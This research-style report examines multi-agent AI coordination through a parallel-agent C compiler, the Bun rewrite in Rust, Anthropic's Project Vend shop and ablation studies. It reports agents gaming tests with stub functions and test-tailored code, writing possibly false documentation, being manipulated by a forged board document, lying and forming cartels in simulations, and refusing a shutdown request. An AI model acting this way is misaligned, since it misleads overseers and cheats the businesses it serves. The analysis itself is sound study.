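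Suppose a new session begins while the compiler still can't handle C's "if" statements. The agent reads the project's README and progress files, which its instructions also require it to keep up to date. It runs some tests, sees the failure and claims the task by adding a file called parse_if_statement.txt to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed the task, the version-control system git rejects the new claim, and the agent has to pick a different task. Otherwise, it fixes the problem in its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim. The loop then starts a new session, in which the agent can learn about the earlier work on "if" statements only from the files.

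The agents had no other way to communicate. When one got stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of failed approaches, which a later session could read. Coordination through traces in a shared environment is called *stigmergy*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with ants that follow and reinforce each other's scent trails.

The experiment therefore doesn't test the strong claim. Every agent received the goal and could look up task context in the files, so the agents started with more information than Cursor's browser workers did. But no agent was responsible for tracking what the other 15 were doing, and Carlini had no procedure for managing high-level goals. Agents mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

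### Tests as a list of unfinished work

That habit worked for a long time because failing tests make good task descriptions. A compiler test consists of a piece of C code and the result it should produce, so an agent can see what to fix and whether it has succeeded. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or the image library libjpeg.

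Carlini put most of the human effort into this environment, finding good test suites, writing programs to check results, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to stop such changes.

Carlini also adapted the tests to the weaknesses of language models. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window, and put the reason for each error on the same line as the word ERROR so that agents could find it by searching. Because agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Different agents got different samples, which together covered many more of the tests.

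Carlini also set the design goals. The compiler had to work like GCC, an established C compiler, support several kinds of processor and use no outside code. But according to the description of the published code, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the human never helped with debugging or commented on code quality.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Running 16 agents in parallel stopped helping when they had to compile the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is a single huge task, unlike a test suite, which contains hundreds of separate ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

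Carlini divided the work again by using GCC, which was known to compile the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files in the smaller group were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC and try again, until it narrowed the fault to a few files. Each agent had a different random group, so they found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Later, the agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

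The kernel's files were as interdependent as before, but GCC could compile all the files that an agent wasn't working on. How tightly subtasks are coupled therefore depends partly on how they can be checked. The agents didn't need to understand the kernel better to benefit from this.

The agents did need someone to notice that the whole team was stuck. Magentic-One's orchestrator checks every round whether the team is making progress, and replans if it isn't. Here Carlini did that job. The files and tests could replace an orchestrator while there were separate tasks to work on, but when those ran out, a person with an overview had to create more.

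### What the agents built

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust that could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It could also build the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

The compiler was still no replacement for GCC. It relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version of that code was over 60 kilobytes and Linux has a limit of 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were buggy. It generated less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. The repository's description later listed a working assembler and linker, but Claude wrote all of that description except one paragraph,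 in which a human warns that the documentation may be false.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, examined the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reports that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which followed standard textbook practice. He thinks the model had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC. If so, the sixteen copies of the model all knew how compilers are usually organised and would make many of the same implicit decisions without discussing them, so Yan's objection to parallel writers is weaker here than it would be for an unfamiliar kind of program.

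Lattner also found design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will do well beyond its test suite. Carlini had warned that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. Yan objects that both this project and Cursor's browser had a simple success criterion that a program could check, which most real software lacks.

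Carlini did not compare the parallel agents with a single agent, so it is uncertain how much working in parallel contributed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) made that comparison, but its teams had a main agent that could delegate. On tasks that involved building a whole program, with the programs chosen at random, teams passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than a single agent did and cost up to 3.8 times as much.

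The gain was larger on hard tasks. On one of them, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. But a single agent reached 75% with one added sentence telling it to examine the original program's behaviour first. Similarly, Carlini's tests and the comparison with GCC may have mattered more to the compiler's quality than the number of agents, even if 16 agents finished sooner than one would have.

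### Why the same idea failed at Cursor

The agents in Cursor's failed team of equals queued for a single locked file. Carlini's agents instead made a separate file for each task, so an agent that lost a claim could move on at once. This difference can't fully explain why Cursor's team failed, because its agents still avoided difficult work after the company removed the locks.

The supply of tasks may matter more, because a preference for small tasks does less harm when somebody has already divided the goal into them. Agents in both projects tended to choose small, obvious steps. In the compiler project, such a step usually meant passing another test, which brought the compiler closer to completion, while at Cursor it could just as easily be work on an obscure web feature.

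The models were different too. Carlini had tried the compiler project with earlier versions of Claude, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but not compile any large real program. Cursor was using models from about the same time as Opus 4.5 when it abandoned its design. Carlini's agents were also not entirely equal. One merged duplicate code, others worked on speed or documentation, and another criticised the overall design and restructured the code. These specialists took on some of the responsibility for the whole project that was missing at Cursor. Neither company changed one factor at a time, so all of these explanations are guesses.

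A controlled experiment provides some evidence that shared tests are important. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different requests that required conflicting changes to the same code. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Set-up | Without the tests | With the tests |
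|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 98% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 38% |
| Two agents in turn, the second building on the first's code | 54% | not tried |

Each parallel agent had only the tests for its own request, which did not show what the other agent needed. Carlini's agents, by contrast, could all run tests for the whole compiler. They also merged their code after every task, so their setup falls somewhere between the second and third rows of the table.

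However, when agents working in turn could also read the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which one agent overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. Agents often judged the earlier edits against the request they had been given themselves, took them for mistakes and replaced them. A record of another agent's work can mislead an agent that doesn't know the reasons for it.

### Bun: 64 agents and a program to copy

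In May 2026 a larger group of agents rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, is fairly clear about who divided the work. Sumner set the main phases and chose the overall approach, which was to translate everything at once and keep the existing architecture. After about three hours of discussion with Sumner, Claude wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. For each phase, Sumner asked Claude for a *dynamic workflow*, which Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes as a script that Claude writes to run many subagents in parallel. Sumner used about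 50 of these workflows.

The scripts took their tasks from lists that already existed or that ordinary tools could produce. The first list was Bun's 1,448 Zig files. After agents had translated those, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next list. Failing commands and tests supplied the rest. For each item, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. As at Cognition, the reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, four workflows ran 16 agents each. A script handed out the tasks during the run, much as a short program did in MAKER.

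For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the scripts when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code were running git commands that could hide or discard each other's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which met the wording of the task but defeated its purpose. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Here again, one sentence was enough to correct a gap in the agents' understanding of the goal, but a person who understood the goal had to write it.

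The rewrite added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, passed on every platform. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, though Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some had been altered to let the Rust version pass. The first stable release in Rust followed in August.

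Like the compiler project, the Bun rewrite had an unusually precise target. The old code showed how every part should behave, and the existing tests could check the new version because they were written in TypeScript, which works the same whether Bun itself is in Zig or Rust. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, since repaired. One arose when an agent translated code that calculated how much space to reserve for long file names. The agent used the fixed number 64 instead, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase. The number stayed, which lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The comment contained the context a later worker needed, but later workers got their tasks from compiler errors and failing tests, and the placeholder had caused neither.

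## A manager agent in a real shop: Project Vend

The agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler could run a test to find out whether a change worked. A shopkeeper has no such test because profit depends on suppliers and customers, and some customers will try to get things for nothing. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, so the two companies gave Claude a manager, also an AI agent.

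### The shop with one agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes the first phase. Claudius, a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

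Claudius found suppliers quickly but was bad at making money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

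Claudius had been told in its prompt to aim for profit and warned about bankruptcy. It could agree in conversation that the discount made no sense, but then gave in when the next customer asked for a favour. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. If so, a second agent that spent less time with customers might be harder to persuade.

### A manager, a seller and a merchandise agent

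Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also titled *Project Vend*, describes the second phase. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and two other agents joined it.

The manager, Seymour Cash, had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. In one message there, Seymour required its approval for all financial decisions, banned margins below 50%, and set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000. The shop had earned $2,649.20 of that, and Seymour gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of the correct $12,350.80.

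The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. It had its own tools for putting images on objects.

Claudius also got better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, track customers and orders, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything without a person.

Suppose a customer asks for a cheaper crate of chocolate milk because the last one came late. Claudius looks up the supplier's price and the delivery time, then asks Seymour for permission to lower the price. Seymour approves or refuses, and Claudius tells the customer. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund explains that a single agent had kept jumping between orders, so by this stage Claudius ran as parallel copies that handled separate Slack conversations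 and shared some memory.

Seymour was only partly an orchestrator. It set targets and controlled spending, but most tasks came from customers, and people had made merchandise a separate job. Project Vend therefore tests supervision more than it tests dividing a goal into tasks.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

The business improved. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. After Seymour was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

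Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost more than the discounts they replace. If a shop gives 20 discounts of $2 instead of 100, it saves $160, but if it also gives 30 refunds of $10 instead of 10, it loses $200. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real shop. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

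Anthropic gives more credit to fixed procedures. It thinks one of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also thinks Clothius worked well, partly because the clear division of roles let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

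These are informed opinions, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and set of agents over the same months and never ran a second shop without a manager for comparison. The customers also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. One shop's figures aren't enough to separate these causes, and discounts might have fallen under Sonnet 4.5 without a manager.

The founders' account of why Seymour was lenient is more useful than the sales figures. They had prompted Seymour to put profit first, but when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two agents held the same view. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, guesses that both were still basically helpful assistants, and that long conversations with each other brought this out. Some nights the agents talked until morning about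 "eternal transcendence". Anthropic also notes that they ran on the same underlying model and so shared its blind spots.

Cognition's reviewer could also use the same model as the writer, but it started without the writer's reasoning. Seymour, by contrast, often heard about a customer from Claudius, which had already accepted the customer's story. Anthropic does not report testing a manager that saw only the price, the cost and the margin.

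### A boardroom coup at the *Wall Street Journal*

In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* attack the shop, first without a manager and then with one. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima reprinted, is the closest thing to a comparison of the two setups.

The first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and began giving in to users after nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel. One of them invented a company rule that Claudius had to stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

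After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter Katherine Long produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve spending and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour accepted it and everything became free again.

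Seymour, the manager, had no more of the relevant knowledge than Claudius, the seller. Both had the goal, but they had no reliable way to tell who could give them orders, and neither seems to have given enough weight to the evidence having come from a customer who wanted free snacks. Seymour had more reason to be suspicious, since the minutes removed its own authority. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that Claudius lost track of its priorities because its context window had filled up. That might explain why Claudius gave in, but it doesn't explain why Seymour, which was there to catch such lapses, missed this one.

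The second version resisted the reporters for a time, but it had a better model as well as a manager, and the reporters had a week's practice. The trial is good evidence that one manager of this kind isn't enough, though it is only weak evidence that a manager helps.

### Which knowledge was missing

Other mistakes had different causes. In one, an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour proposed that the engineer buy 400 pounds from a supplier, and that the shop and the engineer settle any difference from $0.65 a pound. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if it fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

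The model had probably read about that law in training, because it is a well-known curiosity, but neither agent checked. Even a legal version would have been a bet on onion prices, which would not have helped a snack shop. Both agents lacked a sense of the shop's purpose, and the manager did worse than the seller here because it drew up the terms.

The vote on the manager's name, which Claudius ran before Seymour took up the post, went wrong for another reason. Claudius misjudged its own authority and why people were telling it things. According to Petersson, one person convinced Claudius that every Apple employee backed a suggestion, which gained it 164,000 votes. Another persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who would be chief executive, and it announced that a human employee had won, although it had no power to appoint its boss.

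Only one of the recorded mistakes resulted simply from a lack of task context. In 2026 Seymour, the manager, told Claudius, the seller, not to buy an item because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and saw the message only after placing the order. A claim file like those in the compiler project would probably have prevented both agents from handling the purchase, without telling Claudius anything else about the business.

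### Managers and single agents in 2026

Backlund says the arrangement works better with newer models. Seymour now develops new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. Claudius has also become better at avoiding prices that are too low. If this account is right, the manager became useful for dividing the work at about the time Claudius came to need less supervision.

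Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company's shops and cafés have a lead agent, with subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Petersson told him that humans could hardly run the vending machine better, but that the cafés and shops were messier. One of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, started with $100,000 and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A local newspaper visited the store and found no customers and heavy losses, as summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). None of these businesses has an equivalent run by a single agent for comparison.

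A simulation can run the same business with and without a second agent. Andon Labs' first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had a main agent run a vending machine business and instruct a subagent to do the physical work. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and instructed the subagent to stock the machine with goods that weren't there. The main agent then declared the business closed. The error was the main agent's, and a better-informed subagent could have helped only by reporting that the storeroom was empty. Andon Labs did not test the business without the subagent, and the newer version, *Vending-Bench 2*, uses one agent per business.

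*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. In it, seven models ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, using three designs: a single loop that acts and observes, a loop that also reflects on its mistakes, and a planner with an executor. The paper reports each model's best run, which came from the simple loop for four models, the planner design for two and the reflecting loop for one.

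Only two models kept the shop open for all 180 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a planner, sold more goods, but GPT-5.5, in a simple loop, ended with more than twice the net worth, about 24,400 compared with 10,100. Both started with 30,000, so both lost money, and having a planner didn't prevent DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss. A hand-written policy with access to hidden information finished with 131,500. Zhang and colleagues chose the best runs and tried GPT-5.5 only in the simple loop, so we can't conclude from these results that planners are worse.

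*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) controls for computation, though on tasks unrelated to business. With an equal number of model calls, a team with a planner did no better than one agent, and even with two to three times the computation, it only tied.

### How much strategic awareness a shop needs

Carlsmith expects useful systems to have strategic awareness partly because they will have to deal with other actors. The shop supports a modest version of this claim, since its agents lost money whenever they misread what a customer wanted or who had authority over them.

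Simulations show similar results. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may quote absurd prices or swap the goods, and the most successful models negotiate hard or find better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average over a simulated year. In a version with several competing vending machines, Andon Labs' founders have seen Claude models lie, avoid paying refunds and form price cartels.

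In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran rival and partner firms in a coffee trade. When the firms had revenue targets, some agents proposed to a rival that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both would book more revenue, and the rival accepted. To plan this, an agent has to represent its rival's goals. But each firm had a single agent, so the simulations can't show whether a manager could represent those goals while its workers did not.

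Rules can replace some of the understanding. Once Claudius could collect payment first, it didn't need to understand dishonest customers. A rule letting only Andon Labs change Seymour's powers, through a channel closed to customers, would have stopped the coup. *AutoVend* (2026) found that four of five models managed a network of vending machines worse than a rule-based stock-control program. But somebody has to foresee a trick before writing a rule against it, and nobody at Anthropic had written a rule about onions.

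An agent can understand a customer's motives without being close to planning to gain power. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines, one run by a manager agent with two worker agents under it. The agents tried to win customers and enter new markets, as any business might, but none resisted a shutdown, and over several months neither worker tried to overrule its manager. The manager wrote about its "empire" but never acted on the idea. Andon Labs also found that its agents had a poor understanding of their place in the world; one, for example, drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms on behalf of a vending machine.

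By June 2026 another of the company's agents, Vendo, was harder to fool. When journalists at *Fortune* tested it, it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one of them asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Petersson wondered whether it had a self-preservation instinct, but it may have refused because the request came from a customer, who had no authority to close the shop. Obeying such a request would have shown the same weakness that Long exploited. To tell the two explanations apart, Andon Labs would have to send the same request from someone with the authority to make it.

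## Experiments on how much workers are told

Anthropic changed so many parts of its shop at once that nobody can tell which changes helped. A few research teams have run ablations, or similar experiments, on the information workers receive.

### No context, all of it, or a selection

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, ran the most direct test. Their orchestrator can only delegate a task or give the final answer. Each time it delegates, it specifies the new worker's instruction, context, tools and model. It can delegate up to ten times, and each worker has up to 50 steps. Another model call then summarises the worker's record for the orchestrator.

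One GAIA question asks how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. The orchestrator sent its first worker to the wrong catalogue numbers, which belonged to unrelated drawings. It warned the second worker against those numbers in the context field. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in long sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. After ten attempts, the orchestrator gave the right answer, 11. The later workers benefited from a sentence or two about what earlier workers had found, and did not need all the pages the earlier workers had read.

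Ruan and colleagues tested whether this selection matters on 50 GAIA questions, changing only the context field. They left it empty, filled it with the orchestrator's entire context, or filled it with what the orchestrator chose. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and the published percentages are consistent with samples of 19, 27 and 4 questions at those levels. The table converts the percentages into numbers of correct answers.

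| Context field | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | Total (of 50) | Total as a percentage | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 86% |
| Everything | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 | 84% | 84% |
| Selection | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 | 92% | 96% |

The last two columns should agree, but they differ in two of the three rows. An average of 96% would mean 48 right answers, two more than the scores by level imply. The paper also reports a gain of 64 points on a different benchmark, but its own table shows a gain of 19. The scores by level are probably more reliable, since each corresponds to a whole number of questions.

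On those figures the selection came out four questions ahead, which is very weak evidence. Even in the most favourable case, the selection gained four questions and lost none. If context made no difference, each of those four would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would fall on the same side one time in eight. The system's results also vary from one try to the next. It solved 80.0% of all 165 questions with one try and 86.1% with three.

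The results on the full set are another reason for doubt. There, the system with selected context solved 88.7% of level 1 questions, 80.2% of level 2 and 61.5% of level 3. At those rates it should get about 41 of these 50 right, almost exactly what the other two versions scored. The sample may contain easy questions, or the system with selected context may have done unusually well on it by chance.

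Ruan and colleagues explain that workers without context lacked clues from earlier steps, while workers given the full context had to read irrelevant material. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits the decline in performance that Chroma measured with long contexts, but this experiment can't confirm either.

The prompt published for GAIA workers includes the user's original question "for reference", in a separate field from the context. If the experiment used that prompt, even workers with an empty context field knew what the whole job was for, so the experiment varied their task context but not their understanding of the goal.

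### Weaker orchestrators and weaker workers

Ruan and colleagues compared the two roles in the same system by replacing the workers' model and, separately, the orchestrator's model, and running all 165 questions.

| Orchestrator | Workers | Right answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5% | $0.91 |
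| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| None (one agent) | Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% | $0.07 |

The weak orchestrator lowered the system's score by 23 percentage points, more than any change of workers did. But that orchestrator, Qwen3-8B, is much smaller than any of the workers in the table. For a fair comparison, Ruan and colleagues would have had to try it as a worker too.

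Training Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash acting as an orchestrator recovered about half of the loss. The model seems to have learned partly to be more persistent, because it delegated 56% more often after training and the cost per question nearly doubled. Even before training, Qwen3-8B with Gemini workers did better than a single Gemini agent, but at five times the cost, so token use could again explain the difference.

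Google researchers found a slight difference in the other direction, in favour of strong workers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on 100 web-browsing questions. A weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 21% with OpenAI's models, 42% with Anthropic's and 23% with Google's. With the roles swapped, the scores were 19%, 37% and 18%, so the gaps are only two to five questions each.

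The larger effect was that a weak model in either role usually hurt performance. An all-GPT-5 team scored 34%, and an all-Gemini 2.5 Pro team scored 37%. For the Claude team with strong models in both roles, the paper gives 43% in one place and 32% in another. Żywot and colleagues had found that planning limits a team more than execution does. That may be truer for workers with short, well-specified tasks than for a worker that has to judge whether a web page contains what it needs.

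### Workers that receive a recipe

A worker needs less context if its task has clear limits. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied this with *skill packages*, folders of instructions and scripts for one kind of job. An agent normally loads the instructions into its own context window and follows them. Alternatively, it can give them to a new worker, which returns only the result.

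Such a worker receives a task and some input from the main agent, the instructions in the package, and the location of any files that the instructions mention. Its prompt doesn't include the user's request or the main agent's history. One package, for example, turns a security scanner's output into a list of known weaknesses in a program. Its description specifies what the main agent must supply (the scanner's report, the required level of severity and the columns of the final table) and what it will get back (a list of records with eight named fields). Piriyakulkij and colleagues call this an input-output contract.

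The main agent has to repeat itself because the worker doesn't know what it knows. It already has the severity level in its context, but has to write it out again for the scanner worker and perhaps for the next one too. In the experiments, using workers took substantially more tokens in total, but no single context window had to hold as much. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, the longest context in a job was shorter on more than 80% of the tasks.

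The tests used 64 long tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark and two sets of packages. The first set, written by people, contained useful knowledge but rarely described inputs or outputs. With these packages, loading the instructions into the main agent worked at least as well as using workers for every model. With the second set, which had contracts and step-by-step procedures, workers did better, and the smallest models gained most. The workers' advantage also grew when the researchers filled the main agent's context with descriptions of irrelevant tools.

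Whether a narrow worker succeeded therefore depended on how well someone had described its task. This supports the weak claim about decomposition, with two reservations. First, the researchers wrote the second set with help from models that had read records of successful runs on the same tasks, and they left out 23 tasks for which they had no such package. Somebody had already worked out how to divide each job, much as people had supplied the procedure in MAKER. Second, using workers changes what the main agent reads as well as what the worker reads, so the gain may have come mainly from the main agent not having to read the details.

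For the same reason, the study doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the task context from the effect of knowing the user's request. The worker loses both together, except for what the main agent repeats.

In a smaller test with Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers sorted the packages into a hierarchy, so an agent had to choose a category before choosing a package. In the best arrangement, the main agent did the choosing and workers handled only the final, well-described steps. Choosing a category has no clear input or output and depends on what the job needs next, so it makes sense to leave it to the agent that has the overview.

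### Five ways to share one budget

Unlike these experiments, the Google study tests whether a job is worth dividing at all, and it does so on a much larger scale. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements, leaving out one model on two of the benchmarks. The arrangements were a single agent; three agents working separately, with their outputs joined at the end; three agents debating each other; an orchestrator with three workers; and a mixture of the last two. The tools and task prompts stayed the same.

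The table compares a single agent with an orchestrator and workers. The percentages are averages over all the models, and the change is relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
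| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, one worker can read news and regulatory decisions about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third looks at the merger's effect on operations. None of them has to wait for the others. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often stopped before it had gone deep enough.

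But more than two-thirds of the gain came without any planned division of the work. Three agents with no contact with each other and no orchestrator to split up the question did 57% better than one agent. Adding an orchestrator raised the improvement to 80.8%.

The arrangements may not have had equal computation either. Kim and colleagues write that they matched it, but their settings allow a single agent ten steps and three workers up to 45 in total (three steps each in each of five rounds). By their measure of efficiency, orchestrated teams also needed about three times as many tokens per success. If the teams did have more computation, it accounts for part of their gain in finance and makes their loss in crafting more striking.

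### A wall in three moves

One crafting task is to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, which is six blocks of diorite in a grid two high and three wide. It then moves the blocks from its inventory into the grid and crafts the wall. This takes three turns.

One team's orchestrator divided the same job among three workers. The first researched the recipe, which anyone can look up in one turn. The second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third, which made the wall, had a real task, but the orchestrator still had to write three briefs and read three handoffs. Because the budget was limited, those messages left less of it for thinking about the moves.

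Longer recipes make this worse. Each move uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so if two workers plan different moves at the same time, one of the plans goes out of date. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent here, and the three agents without contact did worst, with a loss of 70.0%.

In the study's formal description, every agent starts from the full task, and in this example every agent could see the inventory, so the workers weren't failing for lack of an overview. The study therefore held goal understanding fixed. Its arrangements differ in how much agents hear about each other's work, but they also differ in who checks the results and how often agents talk, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of task context either.

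### Does coupling predict when division helps?

Kim and colleagues conclude that gains depend on how well a task splits into parallel parts or, in this report's terms, that division helps when coupling is loose. The clearest evidence comes from the finance and crafting benchmarks, which the researchers rated almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42) but which had results at opposite extremes.

Coupling between steps is the natural explanation, but the study didn't measure it separately. The complexity score combines coupling with other properties, including how badly teams had done on the benchmark, so it isn't an independent predictor of team performance.

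How well a single agent performs could also explain both results. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help little or not at all once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, and this was the only main result that survived both of their stricter statistical checks. A single agent solved 35% of the financial tasks and 57% of the crafting tasks, so this rule predicts both outcomes without reference to coupling.

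Terminal-Bench could help to separate the two explanations. A single agent solved only 34% of the tasks, which left room for improvement, yet the orchestrated team did worse. Commands on one computer often depend on earlier commands, so coupling explains the loss better. Kim and colleagues instead attribute it to the small number of tools, which gives an orchestrator little to organise. The web search results count against both explanations. The parts of the task are loosely coupled and the single agent did badly, but an orchestrator added nothing, while a team of debating agents gained 9.2%.

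The software results are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had 20 tasks per combination, which gives each score a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models narrows this margin, but all the models attempted the same 20 tasks, and a different 20 might have been easier or harder to divide.

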